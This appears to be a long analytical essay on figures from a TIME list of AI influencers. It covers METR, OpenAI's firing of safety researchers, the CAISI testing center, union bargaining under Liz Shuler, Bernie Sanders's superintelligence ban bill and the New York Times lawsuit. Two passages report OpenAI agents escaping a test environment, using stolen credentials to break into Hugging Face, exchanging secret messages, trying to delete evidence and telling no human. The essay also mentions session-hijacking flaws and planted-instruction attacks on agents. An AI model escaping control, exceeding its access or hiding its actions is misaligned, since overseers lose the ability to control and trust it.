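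METR's numbers are therefore among the first that an official sees when asking how urgent the problem is, though this doesn't prove that any minister made a different decision because of METR. That influence may not always have the effect Barnes wants. She told TIME in 2024 that "eventually, we'll need regulation", but a chart of exponential progress could also persuade investors to put more money into data centers.

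### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs company employees who will talk to it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI later fired three of its safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

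OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers wrote that Balesni, who was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also warned that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term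 interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have had the job of talking to METR and still have told it something confidential under OpenAI's rules. The main questions are what the three shared and whether OpenAI would have dismissed other employees for the same thing. OpenAI hasn't specified the information, so outsiders can't judge how serious any breach was. It may have legal reasons for its silence, but employees who don't know what they can share will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

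The episode is fairly good evidence that OpenAI cares what METR learns. It also shows how easily a developer can limit METR's influence. OpenAI could do so without banning METR from its offices if OpenAI employees become too nervous to answer METR's questions.

### Arvind Raman and government testing

Arvind Raman, an engineer and former dean at Purdue University, directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department, and is acting head of its AI testing center, CAISI. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness.

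Unlike METR, CAISI can work with government specialists who know classified details about nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, so it can recognize a dangerous answer that an outside tester might miss. Its parent department also administers export controls, so CAISI's findings can reach officials with legal power over an AI company, which gives a developer more to lose from refusing Raman than from refusing Barnes.

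But CAISI has also gotten products changed without forcing anybody. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI had good reason to fix the flaws, because they threatened its customers, and it did so within one business day. Evaluators most need outside backing when their results would delay a profitable release rather than help the developer, as these did.

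Government backing makes CAISI less independent. In September 2025 it reported that agents based on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow instructions planted by an attacker. The finding may well be right, but it suited an administration that wants other countries to buy American AI. An equally damaging report on an American company would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

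Raman's influence comes almost entirely from his office. TIME's 2024 list included Elizabeth Kelly, who then directed the same institute, so the magazine has honored two people for nearly the same job. If Raman left, his successor would inherit the staff, the agreements with developers and the connection to the Commerce Department. Barnes would be harder to replace in one respect, because METR exists partly due to her decision to leave OpenAI. But METR now has an experienced staff and could probably continue without her, since most of its best-known work already lists someone else as first author.

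### Sanmi Koyejo and what tests measure

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, studies whether AI tests measure what people think they do. He works without privileged access or the backing of a government agency.

Koyejo's best-known work on this is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which he wrote with Rylan Schaeffer and Brando Miranda. Other researchers had reported that language models suddenly gain abilities, such as arithmetic, once they reach a certain size. This was worrying because nobody can prepare for a dangerous ability that appears without warning. Koyejo and his coauthors argued that many of these jumps come from how the models' answers are scored.

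Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, its score is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily, but someone who sees only the test score would think it couldn't do arithmetic at all and then learned quickly. The three researchers looked at a large collection of language model tests and found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

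Sudden changes can still be harmful. A user who needs a correct ten-digit number gets no value from nine correct digits, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. The argument matters more for forecasting, because an evaluator who tracks accuracy per digit can anticipate the jump.

METR's pass-or-fail scoring could create the same illusion. Kwa and colleagues checked for this by repeating part of their analysis with partial credit, and o3 was still above the long-run trend.

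Koyejo's influence is the hardest of the three to trace to a particular decision. His work could slightly improve hundreds of tests, including some of METR's and CAISI's, if it leads evaluators to choose better scoring methods. But no developer is likely to delay a model because of something he published. Other statisticians were also working on how to score AI models, so the field would probably have learned the same lesson a little later without him.

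## Liz Shuler and the unions' bargaining over AI

Liz Shuler is president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members. She wants employers and politicians to limit how companies use AI at work. Like Beth Barnes, she can't order an AI developer to do anything, but unions can apply pressure that evaluators can't, since their members can strike, file grievances and vote. Those members answer to their own unions, so Shuler's influence depends on what she can persuade the unions to do.

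### Why TIME listed her

Shuler comes from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), according to The STAND's *Shuler and Redmond reelected to lead AFL-CIO* (2026). IBEW members' work includes wiring data centers. In 2021 Shuler became the AFL-CIO's first woman president and founded its Technology Institute. In December 2023 she agreed to a partnership with Microsoft on worker training and policies for responsible AI. She told Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*, that she wished more chief executives would take "that leap of faith".

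TIME's *Liz Shuler* (2026) is mostly about electoral politics. In February 2026, labor leaders warned California Governor Gavin Newsom that opposing AI regulation could cost him their support if he runs for president in 2028. TIME presents this as the start of Shuler's plan to make AI a central political issue. Less than four months later, Newsom signed an executive order on AI and jobs, which TIME takes as a sign the pressure was working.

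Shuler said the recognition "belongs to every worker fighting for fair, safe and equitable jobs", according to The School Leader's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler Named to TIME’s Fourth Annual List* (2026). The announcement credits her leadership for the AI protections that unions have won in their contracts, which is generous because the AFL-CIO doesn't negotiate them.

### What a federation president can do

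Each member union bargains with its own employers and decides for itself whether to strike. Shuler can't sign a contract for actors or nurses, and she can't stop electricians from building a data center. She can do several other things:

- lobby Congress, and coordinate lobbying in the states through the federation's state branches
- endorse candidates and send volunteers to campaign for them
- pay for polls, training and model policies that a small union couldn't afford
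- bring union leaders together to agree on a common position

Unions join the federation voluntarily and can leave. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Teamsters left in 2005. The SEIU returned in January 2025 with about two million members, which accounts for much of the federation's growth under Shuler. A president who pushes a large union too hard risks losing its dues and volunteers, so Shuler mostly has to lead by finding positions nearly everyone can accept.

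### How many jobs AI has cost

In a speech at the National Press Club on April 28, Shuler called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Job losses so far are much smaller than her warning suggests. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled.

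AI accounted for a quarter of all layoff announcements in March, according to Weykamp (2026) in *Punching In*. Such announcements cover only a small share of layoffs, mostly at large companies.

Companies' own explanations are also a poor guide. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors prefer that explanation to weak sales. Another might use AI to avoid hiring graduates, which wouldn't appear in layoff counts. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require the Labor Department to publish quarterly data on layoffs, hiring and retraining linked to AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) described federal action as stalled in April.

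Shuler's claim is more plausible as a forecast. In the same speech, she cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7% of US workers within ten years. That would be roughly 11 or 12 million people, or nearly 100,000 a month, almost 20 times the rate of layoffs that companies have blamed on AI so far. Models are improving quickly enough that this can't be ruled out.

AI is also creating jobs, though mostly for different people. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure wouldn't show whether workers are ahead, because it counts extra construction jobs that exist now, while the layoffs are a total over three and a half years, and many of the people laid off have since found other work. The construction jobs may also disappear when the building boom ends. And a laid-off copywriter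 can't easily take one, since an electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years.

### AI clauses in union contracts

Unions have the most direct influence over AI through their contracts, because an employer that breaks one can lose in arbitration. Two recent examples come from journalism and film.

#### Notice and bargaining at POLITICO

The PEN Guild, the journalists' union at POLITICO, ratified its first contract in 2024. In *Politico, E&E News union gear up for AI fight*, Roush (2025) quotes the guild's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, as saying the company must give 60 days' notice of technology that will "materially and substantively impact bargaining unit job duties". The company must also bargain in good faith before introducing such technology, and AI used in newsgathering must follow POLITICO's ethical standards and have human oversight.

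POLITICO introduced two AI products. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate on the homepage without human editing. The other wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, citing the journalists' articles. The guild filed grievances in August 2024. In November 2025, an arbitrator found that POLITICO had violated the contract on notice, bargaining and oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). In May 2026, the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026).

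This is unusually good evidence of influence. Without the clause, POLITICO could have kept both products and ignored the complaints, as a newsroom with no union contract could. But the clause is modest, since it lets POLITICO introduce almost any AI tool after giving notice, bargaining and assigning an editor to check the output. The dispute also took about 21 months, during which AI models improved a great deal.

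The arbitrator relied partly on the tools' errors, writing that AI as POLITICO used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That reasoning will get weaker as models make fewer mistakes, but the duty to give notice and bargain applies however good the tool is.

Shuler had little to do with the result. The local union that won the case belongs to the NewsGuild, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, an AFL-CIO member. That local also represents employees of the AFL-CIO, so it bargains with Shuler's federation as their employer.

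#### Synthetic performers in film and television

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated a contract with the major studios that runs from July 2026 through June 2030. It includes rules on synthetic performers, AI-generated actors that don't copy any particular person. Under the terms, producers "do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role" unless it brings "significant additional value", according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026).

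TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that the studio must show this value in comparison with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. The second comparison will make it harder for a studio to argue that only a synthetic would do, because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic can. The actor behind a replica has to consent and gets paid.

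If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and ask for more than the human actor would have earned. For example, suppose a human actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic one $5,000, and the studio thinks it has a 50% chance of losing in arbitration.

| | If damages equal the actor's pay | If damages are $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from using the synthetic | $45,000 | $45,000 |
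| Expected damages | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Expected gain or loss | $20,000 gain | $30,000 loss |

If damages were limited to the actor's pay, the studio would have an incentive to break the rule and risk having to pay them. Larger damages remove that incentive.

The wording still leaves studios a lot of room. A promise about what producers "intend" is weaker than a ban, and the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". The union expects the rules to restrict synthetics to a few edge cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, but the first few arbitrators will largely decide whether that happens. If the arbitrators accept a lower budget as additional value, the clause will protect very few roles.

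About 91% of those who voted approved the contract, but only 19% of members voted. The result is therefore weak evidence of how actors in general feel about the AI terms.

These protections also reach few people, because only about one in nine American workers has a union contract and many of those contracts don't mention AI. In June, Shuler set a target of two million new union members in five years, according to *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles* (People's World, 2026). Even if unions met that target, most workers would depend on legislation for protection.

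### The federation's program

The AFL-CIO set up a task force on state AI policy in the summer of 2025 and that fall published a set of principles called the Workers First Initiative on AI. Its eight priorities are bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright, training, a voice for workers in AI research, transparency, government purchasing and civil rights.

Shuler spent much of the following year promoting it. On March 26, 2026, the federation held a Workers First AI Summit in Washington for union leaders, lawmakers, academics and company representatives. She told them she wanted "to find unconventional partnerships", according to *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reported that two days before the summit, technology executives and Trump administration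 officials had praised AI at an event across town that OpenAI and Google helped fund.

Her April speech drew on a survey of more than 1,200 workers. In the survey, 95% said a human should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% said employers should tell workers if AI is monitoring them. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that only 7% said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors their work, while 70% said it hadn't. Shuler calls this a ten-to-one gap, but some of the 70% may work for employers that don't use AI monitoring and so have nothing to disclose. The federation was also testing its own proposals, and people readily support a protection when nobody mentions the drawbacks it might have. The survey is good evidence that these ideas are popular, but weaker evidence that people would vote based on them.

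She also told the story of a worker who died on the job after an AI system overruled a request for relief. The two published accounts of the speech differ on whether the worker had back pain and asked for a different job, or felt ill and was told to keep working. A case like this could justify requiring a human to review such requests, but someone would first have to establish what happened.

#### The June convention

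AI dominated much of the conversation at the AFL-CIO's June convention in Minneapolis, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Delegates easily passed a resolution committing the federation to campaign for worker protections in every state. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) also demands that employers bargain over how they develop and deploy AI, that governments not let AI decide people's rights, and that AI companies get consent and pay for the copyrighted work they train on.

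The AFL-CIO tells politicians that they can stand with Big Tech's pursuit of profit or with working people, but "you can't do both". Shuler herself, however, works with Microsoft and argues that companies would build better products if they brought workers into the lab. The slogan is compatible with her approach if it is aimed at politicians who oppose all regulation, but it probably makes the federation sound more hostile to AI companies than it is.

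#### Government stakes in AI companies

After the convention, Shuler told Eleanor Mueller of the news site Semafor that she doubted a proposal for leading AI companies to give the federal government equity so that Americans could share in the returns. President Trump had repeated the idea that day, and some people on the left like it too. Shuler said Trump's similar schemes in other industries never seemed to materialize or benefit workers, though she said the federation hadn't taken a position on them. She preferred to change how companies use AI in the first place.

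A stake would probably be a poor substitute for a job. Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in June, according to Brady. A 5% stake would have been worth about $48 billion, or a one-time payment of roughly $140 for each American. The government would need much larger stakes in several companies, or the companies would have to become far more valuable, before payments came close to replacing lost wages.

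But people would most need the money under that second possibility. If AI displaces workers on the scale Shuler fears, AI companies will probably be worth far more, and a stake would pay out to the eight in nine workers whom union contracts don't cover. Her distrust of Trump is a good reason to want the details in writing but a weaker reason to reject the idea, since a union could ask for both equity and workplace protections.

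### Laws the federation has fought over

Unions have had more success in blocking AI legislation than in passing it.

| Measure | What it would do | Federation's position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's "robot bosses" bill | Require human oversight when AI is used to fire workers | For | Passed both chambers in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Stop states from enforcing most of their AI rules | Against | Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025, 99–1 |
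| NO FAKES Act | Protect people against unauthorized copies of their voice and likeness | For | Still a bill in June 2026 |
| PRO Act | Make it easier to form unions and bargain | For | Passed the House in 2021, but not the Senate |

The 99–1 vote was a large victory, but the wide margin makes it hard to credit the federation for it. State attorneys general, governors of both parties, musicians and child safety groups also opposed the moratorium, and it would very likely have failed even if the AFL-CIO had not fought it.

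In 2026 the White House sent Congress an AI framework that included protection against digital replicas, a priority for the entertainment unions, but left out workplace discrimination. Trump dismisses warnings about AI and jobs as a bluff, according to *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), a report in the Swedish labor magazine Arbetsvärlden. Shuler has therefore concentrated on the states.

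California is the most important of the states because most leading AI companies are based there. Shuler joined the heads of five state federations in Sacramento to press for the kind of law Governor Newsom had vetoed, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. In an executive order in the spring, Newsom told state agencies to develop policies, gather data and look for early signs that AI was disrupting work. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios that the order was "not helpful" because it meant more research when workers needed action.

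TIME's inference that union pressure produced the order is plausible but not well supported. Newsom had a strong reason to listen to unions, which provide money and volunteers in Democratic primaries. But voters were also getting more anxious about AI, and other Democrats who might run in 2028 were calling for regulation. Even if the unions made the order more likely, they got a measure that one of their leaders considers inadequate. Newsom's signature on the robot bosses bill, which he had vetoed once, would have been much better evidence of their influence.

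### The 2026 midterms

Shuler told Mueller in June that AI would be "the driving issue" in the coming elections. She planned to get 16 million union members to vote, two million more than in 2022, and to make politicians' response to AI job losses a test for union support. The AFL-CIO represents fewer than 16 million people, so the target presumably included retirees, members' families or unions outside the federation.

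The federation aimed to have 22,500 election workers by July 3 and 180,000 by Labor Day, according to *Unions to mobilize army of 22,500 election workers by July 3* (People's World, 2026). Shortly before the vote, 83% of union members told the federation they were enthusiastic about voting, up ten points from 2022, according to *Voter enthusiasm among union members soars this time around* (Gruenberg, 2026).

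Democrats won both houses of Congress. They carried union households by 22 points in the CNBC Voter Poll, up from eight in 2024 and 16 in 2020, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats widen lead among union households in midterm elections* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO counted a record 639 union members among the winners.

"This blue wave is union-made," Shuler declared, as quoted by Gruenberg (2026), in *AFL-CIO*, an article for the left-wing site People's World. Union voters were a record 15% of the electorate, according to the same article. If they favored Democrats by about 22 points, they added roughly three points to the party's national margin:

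0.15 × 22 = 3.3 points

With the eight-point lead of 2024, they would have added 1.2 points. The difference of about two points could decide close races, but Shuler can't take credit for all of it. Voters outside unions also turned against the president's party, as voters usually do in midterms, and many union members would have done so even if no volunteer had visited them.

It's even harder to show that AI moved these voters. Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for ‘Many vs. Mighty’ Midterms* (2026) lists the causes of union-backed candidates: public health insurance, a higher minimum wage, union rights, immigrant rights, opposition to war and taxes on the rich. AI isn't among them. In the victory statement Gruenberg quotes, Shuler talks about prices, wages, billionaires and voting rights, but not AI. The unions probably helped elect people who will listen to them about AI, but they don't seem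 to have made AI the test that Shuler promised.

### Data centers divide the unions

Shuler has trouble speaking for all workers about AI because some of her members earn their living from it. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction fell nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. According to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), data centers accounted for all of the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July. One IBEW local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of data centers.

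North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and an agreement in April to build a data center campus in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI. Its members also campaign for data centers in local politics. Fortune (2026) reports that in Joliet, Illinois, they sat in the front row of a city council meeting with signs reading "vote yes for union jobs", and that a resident complained they had bullied people. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, said she struggled to find support for her bill to regulate data centers because it was competing with a weaker one that unions backed.

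Other unions want to slow data center construction. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause it until Congress passes safeguards, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026). The public employees' union AFSCME addressed data centers' heavy water use in a resolution at its August convention. In September, Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, argued that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. He was responding to an official of the Virginia electricians' local who had urged the public to support data centers.

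Occupation alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The American Federation of Teachers has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president, Randi Weingarten, doesn't support a national moratorium. Arria reports that some union leaders who embrace AI face objections from their members. A teacher might reasonably worry that a union will be less critical of a company that pays for its training program. The union could answer that teachers will have to deal with AI anyway and are better off learning about it from their union than from a salesperson.

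Shuler's compromise is to support data centers if companies build them with union labor, pay their share of energy and water costs, and consult the community. When Mueller asked whether that meant she wouldn't support a moratorium, she said "No." The convention could easily adopt this position because it requires almost nothing of the building trades. It also offers little to an office worker whose job the finished data center might help automate.

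The construction unions have probably affected AI development more than the rest of the federation has. They have mostly sped it up, by helping companies get data centers approved and built.

### Should unions lead the opposition?

Mills Rodrigo argues that labor has failed to lead the resistance to AI and left it to local protesters. About seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area, and he thinks union leaders are wasting a chance to turn that opposition into a broader campaign.

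Shuler says in TIME, "We are not anti-technology." She opposes "unregulated, unbridled AI" but thinks AI could make work safer and better. This is a reasonable position for someone who represents both nurses and electricians. Stopping a data center in one town may also do little for workers, because the company can build it in another and sell the same AI to the same employers. A rule requiring human approval of every dismissal would protect workers regardless of where the data centers are built.

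But it doesn't fully answer Mills Rodrigo. Someone can like technology and still want to pause construction until workers have legal protections, which is what the nurses' union supports. By ruling out a moratorium, Shuler gives up a threat that might have helped her get those protections.

But Shuler may not have had a credible threat to give up. If she endorsed a moratorium, the building trades would almost certainly keep working and lobby against her, and politicians know it. Her endorsement would divide the federation without slowing construction.

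The construction unions could make a more credible demand. OpenAI and Oracle need thousands of electricians, who are scarce. In return for supplying them, the unions could ask for protections for other workers, such as a promise not to sell AI systems that fire people without human review. US law restricts strikes in support of workers at other companies, but it doesn't stop a union from raising the subject when a company wants a partnership. Shuler is well placed to suggest this because she comes from the electricians' union. But the electricians would have to risk some of their own work for people in other unions, and she can't make them do that.

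## Politicians, publishers, artists and celebrities

Unions can bargain over AI because employers need their members' work. Most of the politicians, artists and celebrities on the list have nothing AI developers need, so they try to change the rules or public opinion instead. Bernie Sanders writes legislation, A.G. Sulzberger's newspaper is in court, Joseph Gordon-Levitt wants Hollywood to agree on terms, and Paris Hilton attracts press coverage when she goes to Congress.

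### Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, a week after TIME published the list, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to do what Sanders had told TIME he wanted. They introduced it on September 23. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the plan, describe four main parts:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
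- a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules and can review models
- up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" (presumably forced dissolution) for companies
- a foreign policy of preventing superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements and export controls

The summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the bill's introduction, gives a similar two-part definition but omits "match". That word matters a lot because the best models of late 2026 already match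 skilled people at many tasks.

In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) bases his case on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He writes that more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and tried to delete the evidence, and that none told a human. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can temporarily lose control of its agents. It supports a pause better than a permanent ban, since OpenAI might learn to contain its agents. Several employees of AI companies still endorsed the whole bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

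#### Objections to the bill

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw models people already use. Besides superintelligence, the bill would prohibit any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or even possess such a system, so a university that had downloaded a strong open-weight model might be breaking the law.

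A ban on machines smarter than people could apply to AI assistants that people already use. Sanders may not mind, because he wants to pause frontier development anyway, but voters who support the ban may not realize this.

Reason points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A developer often can't tell which abilities a model will have until training ends, so a researcher could risk prison by starting a large training run with an uncertain result. But if the law punished only intentional violations, a company could protect itself by not testing for the banned traits.

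Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wants an AI agency and would consider a years-long pause. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) nevertheless opposes the bill because the ban is permanent and unilateral, which he thinks would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He prefers a rule that lets developers build more capable systems only after they convince an independent authority that they can control them. Until a developer can do that, his rule would stop the same projects as Sanders's ban. The main difference is that a regulator could later approve a system without waiting for Congress, which gives companies a reason to work on control.

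His worry about falling behind is serious, because the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. Sanders replies that a superintelligence that escapes human control would be a problem for everyone, whichever country built it. That is a good reason for a global ban, but it doesn't explain how an American ban would stop a Chinese developer. A better reply is that Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. If Anthropic is right that some of them train on Claude's answers, they would have less to copy during a pause. They would probably still catch up, but more slowly than the present gap suggests.

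The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the bill, saying that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). These are large benefits, and Americans might lose many of them under a permanent ban. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone would still accept that loss, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million wouldn't. Most of the disagreement about the bill is over this probability, which neither side can measure.

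#### After the midterms

When Sanders introduced the bill, Republicans controlled Congress and it had almost no chance of passing. Democrats then won both houses in November. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

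Sanders's bill would still have a hard time. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI and can veto any federal law, as Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, which is very unlikely, the sponsors would need Republican votes:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats, on Hashim's highest figures | Republicans needed |
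|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 261 | 29 |

The bill also expires with the current Congress in early January, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again. Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks it could attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

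Investigations are more realistic. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists them among the majority's new powers, along with negotiating spending and blocking the president's nominees. Sanders is the senior member on the Democratic side of the Senate's health and labor committee, so he will probably chair it. He could then call AI executives to testify about jobs without Trump's signature.

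#### Did voters care about AI?

Observers disagree about how much AI helped the Democrats. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll cited in Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. People readily say yes when a pollster names an issue, so that figure probably exaggerates how many votes AI changed.

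Campaign spending is equally hard to interpret. AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Two of these groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But a group can get a perfect record by targeting candidates who are already likely to lose, and a wave election has many of them.

The votes on data centers are much clearer. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local measures went against the industry. Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, counts 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centers. Places where residents already object are most likely to hold such a vote, so the results don't represent the whole country. The votes could still have large effects. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoriums might affect about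 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity.

Sanders cited the measures in a Senate speech on December 1 and called AI a "national emergency". He had asked for a national moratorium on data centers months before the election, but local residents with their own complaints about water, noise and electricity bills would probably have organized without him. His influence is easier to see in Congress, where his proposal for a total ban may have made Casar's narrower one look moderate, though no vote has tested that yet.

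### The New York Times against OpenAI

Sulzberger's newspaper, The New York Times, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in federal court in New York in December 2023, after months of talks about payment failed. It accuses them of copying millions of its articles to train AI models. It also says ChatGPT can reproduce some of those articles almost word for word, and it attached 100 examples to its complaint.

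OpenAI answers that training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. It calls word-for-word reproduction a rare bug and accuses the Times of making tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts, to produce its examples. Judges consider four factors in deciding whether a use is fair:

| Factor | The Times's side | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
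| Purpose of the use | A commercial product that readers can use instead of the newspaper | Learning patterns in language, a different purpose from reporting news |
| Nature of the work | Original, expensive journalism | Mostly facts, which nobody owns |
| Amount copied | Whole articles | As much as training requires, and users rarely see it |
| Effect on the market | Lost readers and lost license fees | ChatGPT is no substitute for a newspaper |

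In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead. In January 2026 he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, which should help settle how rare copying is. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a copied passage, the sample would include about 200 of them. The State of AI noted that the suit was still going when TIME published the list.

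In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of the books at issue when they trained AI on them. But the judge in Meta's case thought that developers would often lose if authors could show that AI output was flooding the market for their work. Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies. The Times can't easily use the piracy argument, so it needs good evidence of harm to its market.

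A court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully copied. If it treated a million articles as separate works, the total would be between $750 million and $150 billion. OpenAI therefore has a reason to settle even if it expects to win.

Sulzberger does better on the counterfactual test than most chief executives on the list, because similar publishers chose differently. The Associated Press, Axel Springer, News Corp and The Washington Post all made deals with OpenAI. The Times could afford to refuse. It spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024, more than most newspapers could consider spending. Somebody else would still have sued without the Times, as eight other American newspapers did in April 2024, but with less money and a weaker set of examples.

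The Times is willing to sell its work to AI companies. In 2025 it licensed articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, roughly 1% of its revenue. Winning its case against OpenAI would raise that price for the Times and probably for other publishers, but losing could leave them all with less bargaining power than they had before Sulzberger sued.

### What Wikipedia and the ITU can decide

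Bernadette Meehan's Wikimedia Foundation supports Wikipedia, another huge source of training text, but she can't copy Sulzberger's strategy. Wikipedia's volunteers publish their articles under a license that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Although the foundation can't sell exclusive rights to the text, it sells fast, reliable access to customers including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It can also block or slow down automated programs that overload its servers.

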